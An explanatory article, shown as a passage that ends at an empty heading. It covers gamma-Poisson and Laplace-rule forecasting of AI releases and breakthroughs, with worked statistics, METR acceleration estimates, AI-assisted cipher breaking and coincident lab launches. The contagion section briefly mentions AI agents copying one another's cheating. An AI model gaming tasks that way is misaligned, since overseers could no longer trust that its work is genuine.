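# When Poisson forecasts of technology and AI events fail: changing rates, clustered events, and what forecasters do about them

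## What does a gamma-Poisson forecast assume?

A gamma-Poisson forecast estimates how many events of some kind will happen in a future period from the number that happened in a past one. It suits events that come at irregular dates, such as large earthquakes or insurance claims. Forecasters also apply it to technology, where the events might be research breakthroughs or releases of new AI models. The forecaster supplies the number of past events and the length of the past period, and the method gives a probability for every possible number of future events, including zero.

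The best-known method related to the gamma-Poisson forecast is Laplace's rule of succession, from the early nineteenth century. If S out of T past trials succeeded, the rule gives the next one a (S + 1)/(T + 2) chance of success. The forecasting group Samotsvety used it to estimate the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) adapts the rule to events that can happen at any moment, and this version is a compact form of the gamma-Poisson forecast.

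A gamma-Poisson forecast assumes that events arrive independently and at a constant but unknown rate. Suppose, for example, that a technology produced 1, 2, 4 and 8 notable events in four successive years, 15 in all.

### The Poisson process

A homogeneous Poisson process models events as arriving independently at a constant rate λ, the expected number of events per unit of time. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes*, a textbook chapter, splits this into two properties. First, the distribution of the number of events in an interval depends on the interval's length and not on when it starts, so the expected number of breakthroughs is the same in 2026 as in 2022. Second, the counts in intervals that do not overlap are statistically independent, so someone who already knows the rate can't improve a forecast for the summer by counting the events in spring.

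The forecast also assumes that events occur one at a time. If they always arrived in pairs, and the pairs followed a Poisson process, both properties would still hold, but the number of events would not follow a Poisson distribution. The same problem arises when a laboratory releases a model in three sizes on the same morning, and counting the launch as one event removes it.

The rest follows from these conditions. Cut a period of t years into a very large number m of equal slots, so short that two events almost never share one. Each slot contains an event with probability p = λt/m, independently of the others, and the total is binomial, like the number of heads in m tosses of a heavily biased coin. As m grows, the binomial probabilities converge on the Poisson distribution:

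P(n events in t years) = (λt)^n × e^(−λt) / n!

A binomial count has mean mp and variance mp(1 − p). Here mp stays at λt while p shrinks towards zero, so the variance approaches λt too. A Poisson process that averages four events a year therefore has a standard deviation of two. Because a single parameter sets both the mean and the variance, a forecaster cannot adjust one without the other. Counts are overdispersed when their variance exceeds their mean. Gregory Gundersen's *A Poisson–Gamma Mixture Is Negative-Binomially Distributed* (2019) points out that a plain Poisson model cannot accommodate this. The invented record looks overdispersed, since its yearly counts average 3.75 and have a sample variance of 9.6, though a formal test on only four counts has to allow for considerable chance variation.

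Setting n = 0 gives the chance of no events in t years, e^(−λt), so the gaps between events follow an exponential distribution. This distribution is memoryless. If nothing has happened for t years, the chance that nothing happens for another x years is e^(−λ(t+x)) / e^(−λt) = e^(−λx), the same as at the start. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a passenger who has waited 15 minutes for a bus. If a bus comes every 16 minutes, the wait is almost over, but if the bus often breaks down, a 15-minute wait suggests a longer delay. If the bus follows a Poisson process, the time already waited does not change how much longer the passenger should expect to wait. Equivalently, the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that the next event happens now given that it has not happened yet, is always λ in a Poisson process with a known rate.

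The best general reason to expect real events to be approximately Poisson is that they often have many sources. The sum of many independent processes, each with a small rate compared with the total, tends to be approximately Poisson even if none of the processes is, because events that fall close together usually come from different sources. Releases from a hundred unconnected laboratories could look Poisson even if each one followed a timetable. The argument does not apply to four laboratories that watch one another closely, because there are too few of them and their releases may not be independent.

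### Adding the gamma distribution

In practice, no one knows λ. A forecaster could estimate it by dividing events by years, which gives 3.75 a year in the invented record, and put that number into the Poisson formula. Breheny warns in a course on Bayesian modelling that this forecast leaves out the uncertainty in the estimate, so its intervals are too narrow.

The Bayesian alternative describes the unknown rate by a probability distribution, and the gamma distribution is the convenient choice. With shape a and inverse scale b, its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), its mean is a/b and its variance is a/b². Now suppose that S events occur in T years. The likelihood of that record, as a function of λ, is proportional to λ^S × e^(−Tλ). Bayes' theorem tells the forecaster to multiply the two:

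λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) × λ^S e^(−Tλ) = λ^(a+S−1) e^(−(b+T)λ)

The product is another gamma density, with shape a + S and inverse scale b + T. Updating is therefore just addition, events onto a and years onto b, and it is natural to read the prior as an earlier record of about a events in b years. (glmbayes' *Gamma–Poisson Conjugacy for One Count Rate* reads it as a − 1 events. That difference of one event will matter shortly.)

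The posterior depends only on the total number of events and the total observation time. The records 1, 2, 4, 8 and 8, 4, 2, 1 and 4, 4, 4, 3 all produce the same posterior, because under a constant rate the order of the counts carries no information about λ. A forecaster who thinks the doubling in the first record is meaningful is no longer assuming a constant rate.

To forecast future counts, average the Poisson formula over the posterior. Writing A for a + S and B for b + T, the integral comes to

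P(n events in the next t years) = [Γ(A + n) / (Γ(A) × n!)] × (B/(B + t))^A × (t/(B + t))^n

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. This is the negative binomial distribution; Akande, in *Gamma-Poisson model II; finding conjugate distributions*, derives it for a single period. Its mean is μ = At/B. Its variance, in the form that John D. Cook gives, is μ + μ²/A. The first term is the Poisson scatter that would remain if someone revealed the true rate, and the second comes from not knowing it. With n = 0 the whole expression collapses to (1 + t/B)^(−A), the chance of no event.

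With a = 1 and b = 0, a choice explained below, the posterior for the invented record has shape 16 and inverse scale 4. The forecast for the fifth year has a mean of 4 and a variance of 5, with a 2.8% chance of no events and a 7.2% chance of eight or more. Under a Poisson distribution with its rate fixed at 4, those probabilities are 1.8% and 5.1%.

### Where the extra event comes from

When there is no natural definition of a trial, the answer from Laplace's rule depends on the definition chosen. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want the chance of another quiet decade. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets 2/3. Byron treats each year as a trial and gets 11/21, about 52%. With N trials to the decade, the answer is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches 1/2 as N grows. The two disagree because they unknowingly started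 from different beliefs. Before any data, Ada's uniform prior gives a decade without earthquakes a probability of 1/2, and Byron's gives it 1/11.

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, had already derived a prior for rates that is the same whatever the unit of time. In his argument, two observers time the same process with watches that run at different speeds. If neither knows anything about the time scale, they have the same knowledge and should use the same prior, f. Their measured rates differ by a factor q, the ratio of the watches' speeds, so their priors describe the same process only if f(λ) = q × f(qλ) for every q. This requires f(λ) to be proportional to 1/λ. This scale-invariant prior gives equal weight to each order of magnitude, so a rate between 0.1 and 1 a year is as likely as one between 1 and 10. It corresponds to a gamma distribution with a = b = 0, and after S events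 in T years, the chance of no event in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^−S.

The prior 1/λ is not a proper probability distribution, because its integral over all positive rates is infinite. One observed event is enough to make the posterior a proper distribution. With no observed events, the exponent is zero, and the formula gives a probability of exactly 1 that nothing happens over any horizon.

Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to add a virtual success, one unobserved event, to the count. They derive it for S = 0 in two ways, by letting Laplace's trials become infinitely short and by applying a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours short computer programs. Adding the virtual event only at S = 0 would make the forecast after no events identical to the forecast after one, so they add it for every S. Under the resulting time-invariant Laplace rule, the chance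 of no event in the next t years, after S events in T years, is (1 + t/T)^−(S+1). Entropic Thoughts' *Laws of Succession* shows Laplace's rule approaching this formula as trials get shorter, using a coin that landed heads four times in the past year. With weekly tosses, Laplace's rule gives a 90.7% chance of a week without heads. Daily tosses give 90.8%, and tosses every minute give 90.9%, which matches the formula's (1 + 1/52)^−5.

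In gamma terms, the virtual success raises a from 0 to 1, and a gamma density with a = 1 and b = 0 is flat, so every rate, however high, is equally likely. This flat prior gives very low rates much less weight than the 1/λ prior does. The choice of units doesn't explain the difference, because changing units only multiplies the flat prior by a constant, which cancels in the update. Jaynes observed that the uniform prior in Laplace's original rule describes someone who began in complete ignorance, has since seen one success and one failure, and therefore knows that both can happen. A forecaster who adds a virtual success likewise claims to know that the event is possible.

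Sevilla and Erdil also drop the first event from the count when the period starts at that event. Records often start this way because nobody can tell how long people had been in a position to notice an event. Such a period is certain to contain an event, so the first one gives no information about the rate. Dropping it cancels the virtual event they add, which makes the exponent S. If the forecaster fixed the period on other grounds, the exponent is S + 1. The invented record covers four whole calendar years, so its exponent is S + 1, which is 16.

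### Earthquakes in Chile

Sevilla and Erdil apply the rule to Chilean earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, estimating in mid-2022 the chance of another before 2030, 7.5 years away. If the forecaster knows only about the latest one, in September 2015, roughly seven years earlier, the exponent is 1 because the period starts at that event. The chance of no such earthquake is then (1 + 7.5/7)^−1, or 48.3%, so the chance of at least one is 51.7%.

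Including the quakes of April 2014 and February 2010 makes T 12 years and S 3, so the rule gives a (12/19.5)^3 = 23.3% chance of no quake and a 76.7% chance of at least one. Sevilla and Erdil give 37.8% and 62.2%. They calculate directly from the 1/λ prior, dropping the first quake without adding the virtual success, so their exponent is 2 instead of the 3 in their own table of recommendations. The virtual success changes the forecast by more than 14 percentage points and accounts for nearly all of the gap they report between their answer and Laplace's rule with monthly trials, which gives 24% for no quake.

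The extra event makes little difference over a longer record. The fourteenth most recent such quake struck in 1906, so by their rounding the record has 14 events in 116.5 years. An exponent of 14 gives a 41.8% chance of no quake, and the 13 they use gives 44.4%.

The choice of record makes a bigger difference. Using fourteen quakes in 116.5 years instead of three in 12 lowers the estimated rate from 0.25 to 0.12 a year, and the forecast chance of at least one quake from 77% to 58%. Perhaps the rate rose in recent decades, or perhaps Chile had a run of bad luck. A constant-rate model allows only for bad luck, so anyone who accepts the model should use the longest reliable record. People who forecast technology rarely do this. They use the last few years because they suspect that older ones no longer apply, which means they already doubt that the rate is constant.

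### Independent only when the rate is known

A gamma-Poisson forecast assumes that counts in separate periods are independent once the rate is known, which is a weaker assumption than the full independence of an ordinary Poisson process. The forecast uses a Poisson process whose rate is uncertain, called a mixed Poisson process, and the definition in *On the equivalence of various definitions of mixed Poisson processes* (2016) requires only this conditional independence. When the rate is unknown, each event is evidence of a high rate and so raises the forecast of later events. In the invented record, an event on the first morning of the fifth year would raise the expected rate from 16/4 = 4 a year to almost 17/4 = 4.25. The forecast counts for years five and six have a correlation of 0.2.

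Pfeifer's encyclopedia entry on the gamma-mixed case, *Pólya-Lundberg Process*, gives a formula for this effect that amounts to a forecast rate of (a + n)/(b + t) after n events in t years. The entry also describes another way to get the same process. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn of black and white balls and puts it back with extra balls of the same colour, so each white ball drawn makes further white ones more likely. In the limit of very many draws and very few white balls, the number of white balls drawn has the same distribution as a gamma-mixed Poisson count.

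This urn is a model of contagion, in which each event raises the chance of further events. It assigns each possible history the same probability as a model with a constant but unknown rate, where events only provide evidence about that rate. Forecasters therefore can't tell the two models apart from the dates of events, however many they have. Only an intervention could distinguish them, because preventing one event would lower the later count if the contagion were real but leave it unchanged if the rate were constant.

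The negative binomial's variance exceeds its mean because the forecast allows for uncertainty about a single rate. This does not take care of overdispersion, because the model still assumes that yearly counts scatter around one mean as Poisson counts do. As the record lengthens, A grows, the extra term μ²/A shrinks, and the forecast narrows to an ordinary Poisson one. This happens even if the yearly counts in the record vary far more than any Poisson process would allow.

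### Why the forecast falls while nothing happens

A constant rate means a constant hazard, yet the forecast hazard declines. Taking the logarithm of (1 + t/T)^−(S+1), differentiating with respect to t and changing the sign gives

forecast hazard after t eventless years = (S + 1)/(T + t)

For the invented record, this is 4 a year at the start of year five, 3.6 after six quiet months and 3.2 after a quiet year. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains the decline as a change "in the observer, not in the object being observed." A quiet month is more probable under a low rate than under a high one, so each quiet month shifts belief towards the low rates.

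If no events have occurred, the rule exactly reproduces the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last much longer. After T years without an event, the chance of a further t quiet years is T/(T + t), which equals one half when t = T. The median wait is therefore another ten years after ten quiet years, and another twenty after twenty.

A falling forecast is therefore not evidence that a field is slowing down. Ord shows that the effect can persist even when the true hazard is rising. If the forecaster knows that the hazard grows as some power of time but has a uniform prior over its scale, the forecast hazard still falls in the long run. The effect disappears if the growth is exponential. It also depends on giving some probability to rates near zero. If the forecaster is certain that the rate exceeds some floor, the forecast hazard levels off at that floor. For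 example, a forecaster who is sure that an industry will keep producing at least one new model a year should not forecast less than one a year, however long it has been since the last model.

### What the rule's authors warn about

Sevilla and Erdil offer their formula as a rule of thumb. They warn that the virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely, so the rule overstates the chance of an event that background knowledge suggests is a long way off, especially when the record is short. The rule is also unreliable when the forecast period is much longer than the record. Someone who has watched for one month and seen no event would get a probability of 120/121, or about 99%, that one will occur in the next ten years. Where comparable cases exist, Sevilla and Erdil prefer to build a prior from those, as Tom Davidson did for artificial general intelligence.

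*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same complaint about unprecedented events, noting that Laplace's rule gives an event a 50% chance in the first time step. It adds that the rule suits AI badly because it treats events as independent, "whereas presumably technology improves over time". Improvement is a good reason to doubt the rule, but the assumption it violates is the constant rate. Breakthroughs could become likelier every year and still be independent of one another. A better gamma prior would not fix this, even one built carefully from comparable cases, because any gamma prior expresses uncertainty about which constant rate is the true one and gives no weight to a rate that changes.

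## Why would the rate of breakthroughs or model releases change?

A constant rate suits breakthroughs and model releases less well than it suits earthquakes, partly because breakthroughs and releases depend on deliberate effort. The money, labour and computing power that people put in vary from year to year, and so do their reasons for announcing results. Some of these changes raise the rate and others lower it, and a forecaster also needs to know which can continue.

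### Growing inputs

More money, researchers and computing power raise the rate as long as each unit of them keeps producing about as much. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so total growth would speed up even if neither company grew any faster than before.

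New entrants raise an industry's release count. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 8 releases of flagship text and reasoning models from seven laboratories in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in 2026 by mid-July. Segreto attributes much of the rise to more laboratories joining in.

If each new idea takes more work to find than the last, though, growing inputs may only keep the rate steady. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that before AI began to help much with research, hiring and extra computing power made up for diminishing returns, and progress stayed steady. On that account, the rate would fall if inputs merely grew more slowly, for example because chips or electricity ran short.

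### AI that speeds up AI research

AI that does part of the research acts like extra labour, so it raises the rate. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how much help would double one company's pace of progress. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). With experiment compute fixed, doubling that pace takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times.

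Cotra raises the figure to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. The agreement between these figures is only modest support for the estimate, because the equal weights are an assumption. If labour had a weight of one third, the same calculation would give 8 to 27 times the labour instead of 4 to 9.

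The argument also implies that a fixed amount of AI help raises the rate only temporarily. Because ideas get harder to find, the help has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace. It may well keep growing if each new model is better at research than the last, but then one event raises the chance of the next, so the events are no longer independent and the rate is no longer constant.

### Competition and smaller releases

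Competition raises release rates. Segreto argues that a laboratory that slows down loses customers to its rivals within a quarter. Competition affects releases more than breakthroughs, since a company can respond to a rival by launching an existing model a month early.

A laboratory can also split one large release into several small ones. Segreto attributes part of the recent drop in the time between releases to this, and points out that a laboratory can make the switch only once. The switch moves the release rate to a higher level, where it stays, but in a table of yearly counts it looks just like acceleration. A forecaster who extrapolates the rise will expect further increases from a change that has already had its full effect.

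For OpenAI, the number of model releases can differ widely from the number of fully retrained base models. GPT-4.5 came out on February 27, 2025. The next fully retrained base model was GPT-5.5, released on April 23, 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026) lists six other models that OpenAI released in the 420 days between them, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4.

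### Harder problems, funding slumps and drifting definitions

Researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so the rate of solutions falls unless effort increases or tools improve. The effect is strongest for a closed list. If a forecast counts solutions to fifty specific open problems, each solution leaves fewer to solve, and the total cannot exceed fifty.

Funding slumps also lower the rate, often abruptly. AI research went through two such slumps, known as "AI winters", one beginning in the mid-1970s and the other in the late 1980s. Projects that are already funded continue for a year or two, so recent counts can stay high just before the rate drops.

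If the definition of an event drifts, the count can rise or fall even when the underlying activity stays the same. Segreto notes that whenever models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, the field invents a harder one. "A new record on the leading benchmark" therefore becomes harder to achieve over the years, which lowers its rate. Companies may also give new version numbers to smaller improvements, which raises the rate of "new models". Forecasters can correct for this by writing down one definition and applying it to the whole record, including the early years.

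### How fast do laboratories release models?

Segreto reports that the average gap between Anthropic's releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 days to 52 and then 35 over the same periods. Both companies' release rates appear to roughly double every year.

ScriptByAI's timeline gives the dates of Anthropic's early launches, starting with Claude on March 14, 2023, and a table from the research group Epoch AI gives most of the later ones up to December 2025. These dates reproduce Segreto's averages of 116 and 55 days exactly, but only if the calculation leaves out every gap that spans a New Year. Both years' averages therefore exclude the 125 days between October 22, 2024 and February 24, 2025, when Anthropic released nothing. Assigning each gap to the year in which it ended gives averages of 126 days for 2023, 112 for 2024,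 66 for 2025 and 39 for 2026 up to June 9. The gaps shortened only slightly before 2025, and by less than half each year after that.

The OpenAI figures appear to have a different problem, which is that they count a small model in 2025 but leave one out in 2024. Epoch AI's dates give Segreto's average gap of 52 days between releases for 2025 if the list includes o3-mini, but the 103 days for 2024 seems to exclude GPT-4o mini. Including it would lower the 2024 average to about 70 days, and the fall from 2024 to 2025 would be about a quarter instead of a half.

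The choice of what to count matters even more. The 2026 dates in the table below are February 5 for Claude Opus 4.6 (Headless Mode, *Claude Opus 4.6*), April 16 for Opus 4.7 (Anthropic release notes, 2026), and July 24 for Opus 5 (later Anthropic notes).

| Laboratory | Releases counted | Gaps in days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whole-number generations, Claude 1 to Claude 5 | 119, 237, 444, 383 |
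| Anthropic | Opus models, Opus 4 to Opus 5 | 75, 111, 73, 70, then two averaging 50 |
| OpenAI | Whole-number generations, GPT-4 to GPT-6 | 877, then at most 468 |
| OpenAI | Numbered models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | 98, 28, then three averaging 44, then at most 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 223 from the first preview, or 154 from the last |

By generation, Anthropic has slowed down since 2023. By Opus model, its average gap fell from 93 days in 2025 to about 60 in 2026, a drop of about a third. Neither count is wrong. Someone forecasting the arrival of Claude 6 needs the first row of the table, and someone forecasting whether Anthropic will release anything at all next month needs the fuller tally. (The upper limit for GPT-6 comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which dates GPT-6.2 to November 18.)

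The published tallies disagree about whether Google's releases slowed or sped up in 2026. Segreto finds that the gap between releases widened. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) shows Google releasing models at a steady rate through 2025, then much faster in the second quarter of 2026. Interim versions probably explain much of the disagreement, because SwiftAlerts excludes minor ones. Epoch AI's table lists three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between April and June 2025. Counting all three makes 2025 look busy and 2026 slower, while counting them as one model shrinks or removes the slowdown.

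SwiftAlerts counts 6 releases from Anthropic and 5 from OpenAI in the year to mid-2026. The gaps between releases in Segreto's data imply about twice as many, but both companies are speeding up in both tallies. SwiftAlerts warns that the cause could be AI that helps build its successors, more funding, or a decision to release more often. Forecasters cannot separate these causes using release dates alone, which matters because a decision to release more often is a one-time change.

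### Has AI progress accelerated?

Researchers have tried to measure progress directly by how well models perform. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that even on these measures, more frequent releases can by themselves make progress look faster, so in one analysis it draws a line between successive record-setting models to get a value for every day.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to earlier data on each of four measures of capability and checked the curves' predictions against later models. On three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

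A pair of lines suggests a change-point, a date at which the rate jumps to a new level and stays there. But several curves that keep accelerating predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the data did not show whether the speed-up was over. Later evidence favours further acceleration. One of the measures, METR's time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

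The dispute in late 2026 is over how much Anthropic has sped up, and why. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an index combining many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

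That interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable methods give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

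The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with the old pace before and after it, but considers that explanation untenable given the unreleased models. Someone who forecasts from public releases may therefore learn of a change in the rate months after it happens.

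According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the figure across all companies is lower, at 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is good, but it is consistent with a wide range of speeds and doesn't justify applying a factor of two to the whole industry.

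Even if forecasters knew how fast AI models were improving, they would still not know how often laboratories will release new ones. A laboratory that improves its models twice as fast can release them twice as often, or keep its old schedule and make each release twice as large an improvement.

### Milestones set as thresholds on a trend

The speed of progress matters most directly when the event is a measure reaching some level, such as a time horizon of 100 hours. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours. If the horizon doubles every d months, the time it takes to grow from H to K is

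d × log₂(K/H)

Growing from 27 hours to 100 takes 1.89 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is about 6.8 months.

A constant rate cannot describe this wait. The chance of crossing next week is almost zero, because the horizon would have to nearly quadruple at once. Suppose a forecaster gives the crossing date a normal distribution with a mean of 6.8 months and a standard deviation of 1.5. The monthly hazard is then about 0.0002 after one month, 0.05 after four months and 0.53 after 6.8 months. A Poisson process with the same average wait has a constant monthly hazard of 0.15, which gives a 14% chance of crossing in the first month.

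When an event depends on progress reaching a threshold, each month without the event brings the crossing closer and raises the forecast hazard, whereas in a gamma-Poisson forecast such a month lowers it. The hazard keeps rising only while the forecaster trusts the trend. If the forecaster initially gives a 20% chance that progress has stalled for good, the hazard peaks at about 0.42 a month shortly before the eighth month and falls to 0.10 by the tenth, because a stall is by then the more likely explanation for the lack of an event.

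The 6.8-month estimate depends on how time horizons are measured as well as on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed an earlier set of METR's tasks, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would shift the crossing by less than a month. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the milestone is a true horizon of 100 hours, an error that size in the 27-hour figure would shift the crossing by 4.3 months either way. If the milestone is a published figure of 100 hours, most of the error cancels, because it affects both the starting point and the threshold.

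Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A fast stretch of the trend could reflect an easy part of the scale, and a forecaster who extrapolates from it would then predict too early a date for crossing a given threshold.

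People can also disagree about whether a threshold has already been crossed, so a record of such events would need a rule for who decides. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes that threshold. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it, while the company was saying only that it might do so imminently. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met, citing the progress it expected more than the progress it had observed.

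Thresholds can produce the invented record even without randomness. Suppose an index starts at 1 and doubles every year, and a forecaster counts an event each time it reaches a new whole number. It reaches 2 in the first year, 3 and 4 in the second, 5 to 8 in the third and 9 to 16 in the fourth, which makes 1, 2, 4 and 8 events. The fifth year would bring 16 events, but the gamma-Poisson forecast is 4. If the forecaster counted doublings instead, the record would show one event every year.

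## Why would events cluster, or arrive too regularly?

A forecaster who knows exactly how the rate will change can still go wrong if the events are not independent. Events cluster when one development makes several of them likely at the same time (a common cause) or when one event raises the chance of further events (contagion). Events can also arrive too regularly. If a laboratory needs months after each release to prepare the next, its releases will be more evenly spaced than those of a Poisson process. Clustering makes the total number of events harder to predict than a Poisson forecast implies, and regularity makes it easier.

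### A common cause: the unsolved ciphers

Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) reports that people using AI cracked most of them in the month from mid-September 2026, after companies released powerful general-purpose models to the public. An engineer named Carter Church used one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, and he needed to learn very little about codebreaking. Older methods could have solved the cipher in weeks, but historians had more important things to do. Many ciphers on the list had probably gone unsolved for the same reason, so a tool that needed little human time made them all solvable at once.

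When events share a cause, a forecast of their total can be badly wrong even if the forecast for each event is right. Suppose that each of 100 ciphers has a 10% chance of being solved next year. If the solutions are independent, the expected total is 10, with a standard deviation of 3, and the chance of no solutions is about 1 in 38,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a new AI model that would give each cipher an 82% chance of being solved, and that without the model each has a 2% chance. Each cipher still has a 10% chance overall and the expected total is still 10, but the standard deviation is 24 and the chance of no solutions is 12%.

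The forecaster therefore needs to estimate first when the model will arrive, and then how many ciphers it will solve. The same applies to other sets of hard problems that one model might solve together, such as the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

A cluster like this also leaves fewer ciphers to solve. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ones to stay unsolved for years, because there is too little relevant data to help AI with them. A gamma-Poisson forecast made in August would have been far too low for September. One made in October would probably be too high for the following year, because it would include dozens of new solutions in its count.

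### Contagion among codebreakers

Some of the codebreaking successes also led to others. *The MVUEH Break* (Weierud, 2026) describes an Enigma message of July 10, 1941 that every attack since 2005 had failed to break. Carter Leffer asked GPT-6 Astra to try the unbroken messages on Weierud's website. It picked this one and connected it with another message from the same day, which Alex Shovkoplyas had broken in 2017. It then found the key by using a repeated place name as a crib, a guess at part of the hidden text. The two texts were almost identical.

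Weierud added in a comment under Schneier's *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026) that this success inspired an attack on another Enigma message, which succeeded on September 20 with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That model had been available since July 24. If it could already have broken the message then, the break came eight weeks later because nobody had thought to try sooner.

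Contagion can thus work by passing on knowledge or by drawing attention, and the delays can differ greatly. The 2017 solution contributed to another after nine years, while news of the 2026 solution did so within days. Slow contagion may leave no visible cluster, and fast contagion, such as AI agents copying one another's cheating, can look just like the effect of a common cause.

### Could rival releases coincide by chance?

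Rival laboratories sometimes release models on the same day or within a few days of each other. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude both came out on March 14, 2023. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 within minutes of each other (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). Later that year, Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1 and GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, 2026). On September 22, Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that Claude Opus 5.5 and two cheaper GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, had launched within hours of each other.

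Two flagship releases somewhere in the industry could easily fall on the same day by chance. Segreto counted 23 flagship releases in 2026 up to mid-July, which make 253 pairs. If each release fell at random on one of the 141 weekdays in that period, about 1.8 pairs would share a date on average, or slightly fewer after excluding pairs from the same laboratory.

Two matches between the same two companies in under nine months are more surprising. Segreto's averages for the first half of 2026 are one release every 29 days for Anthropic and one every 35 for OpenAI. If the schedules were independent, the two companies would release on the same day about once in 29 × 35 = 1,015 days. From January 1 to September 22 is 265 days, so the expected number of matches is 0.26 and the chance of two or more is about 3%. That assumes the companies are equally likely to release on any day. If they release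 only on weekdays, the chance is about 5%, and if they release only from Tuesday to Thursday, as they did for both matches (Thursday, February 5 and Tuesday, September 22), it is about 12%. These figures also overstate the evidence for a link, because the matches themselves prompted the calculation.

The times of day are better evidence. Two launches at random moments in the same eight-hour working day fall within ten minutes of each other only 4% of the time, so the February launches were probably not a coincidence, unless both companies habitually launch at the same hour. The September launches were about an hour and a half apart, and a gap that short would happen by chance on about a third of shared days.

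Even when two events are probably linked, it may be unclear which prompted the other. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*, describes OpenAI as responding to Anthropic on September 22. But 吕 (2026), in *最高降50%，OpenAI、Anthropic同日降价推新模型*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI went first. The two events may also have had a common cause, since Nolan notes that both companies faced cost-conscious customers and competition from cheaper open-weight models. Those pressures could explain why both offered cheaper models that month, but hardly why they did so on the same day.

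Nobody can build a model in an hour and a half, so any response that day could only have changed the timing of a launch that was nearly ready. Moving a launch forward creates a cluster in daily data and a longer gap afterwards, but it barely affects the yearly total. The total rises only if a rival's release prompts a model that would not otherwise have existed, and such a model would take months to appear. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI as under pressure from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek when OpenAI released new reasoning models in April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's R1. We can't tell from release dates alone whether R1 hastened those models, changed them or made no difference.

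### Why one laboratory can be too regular

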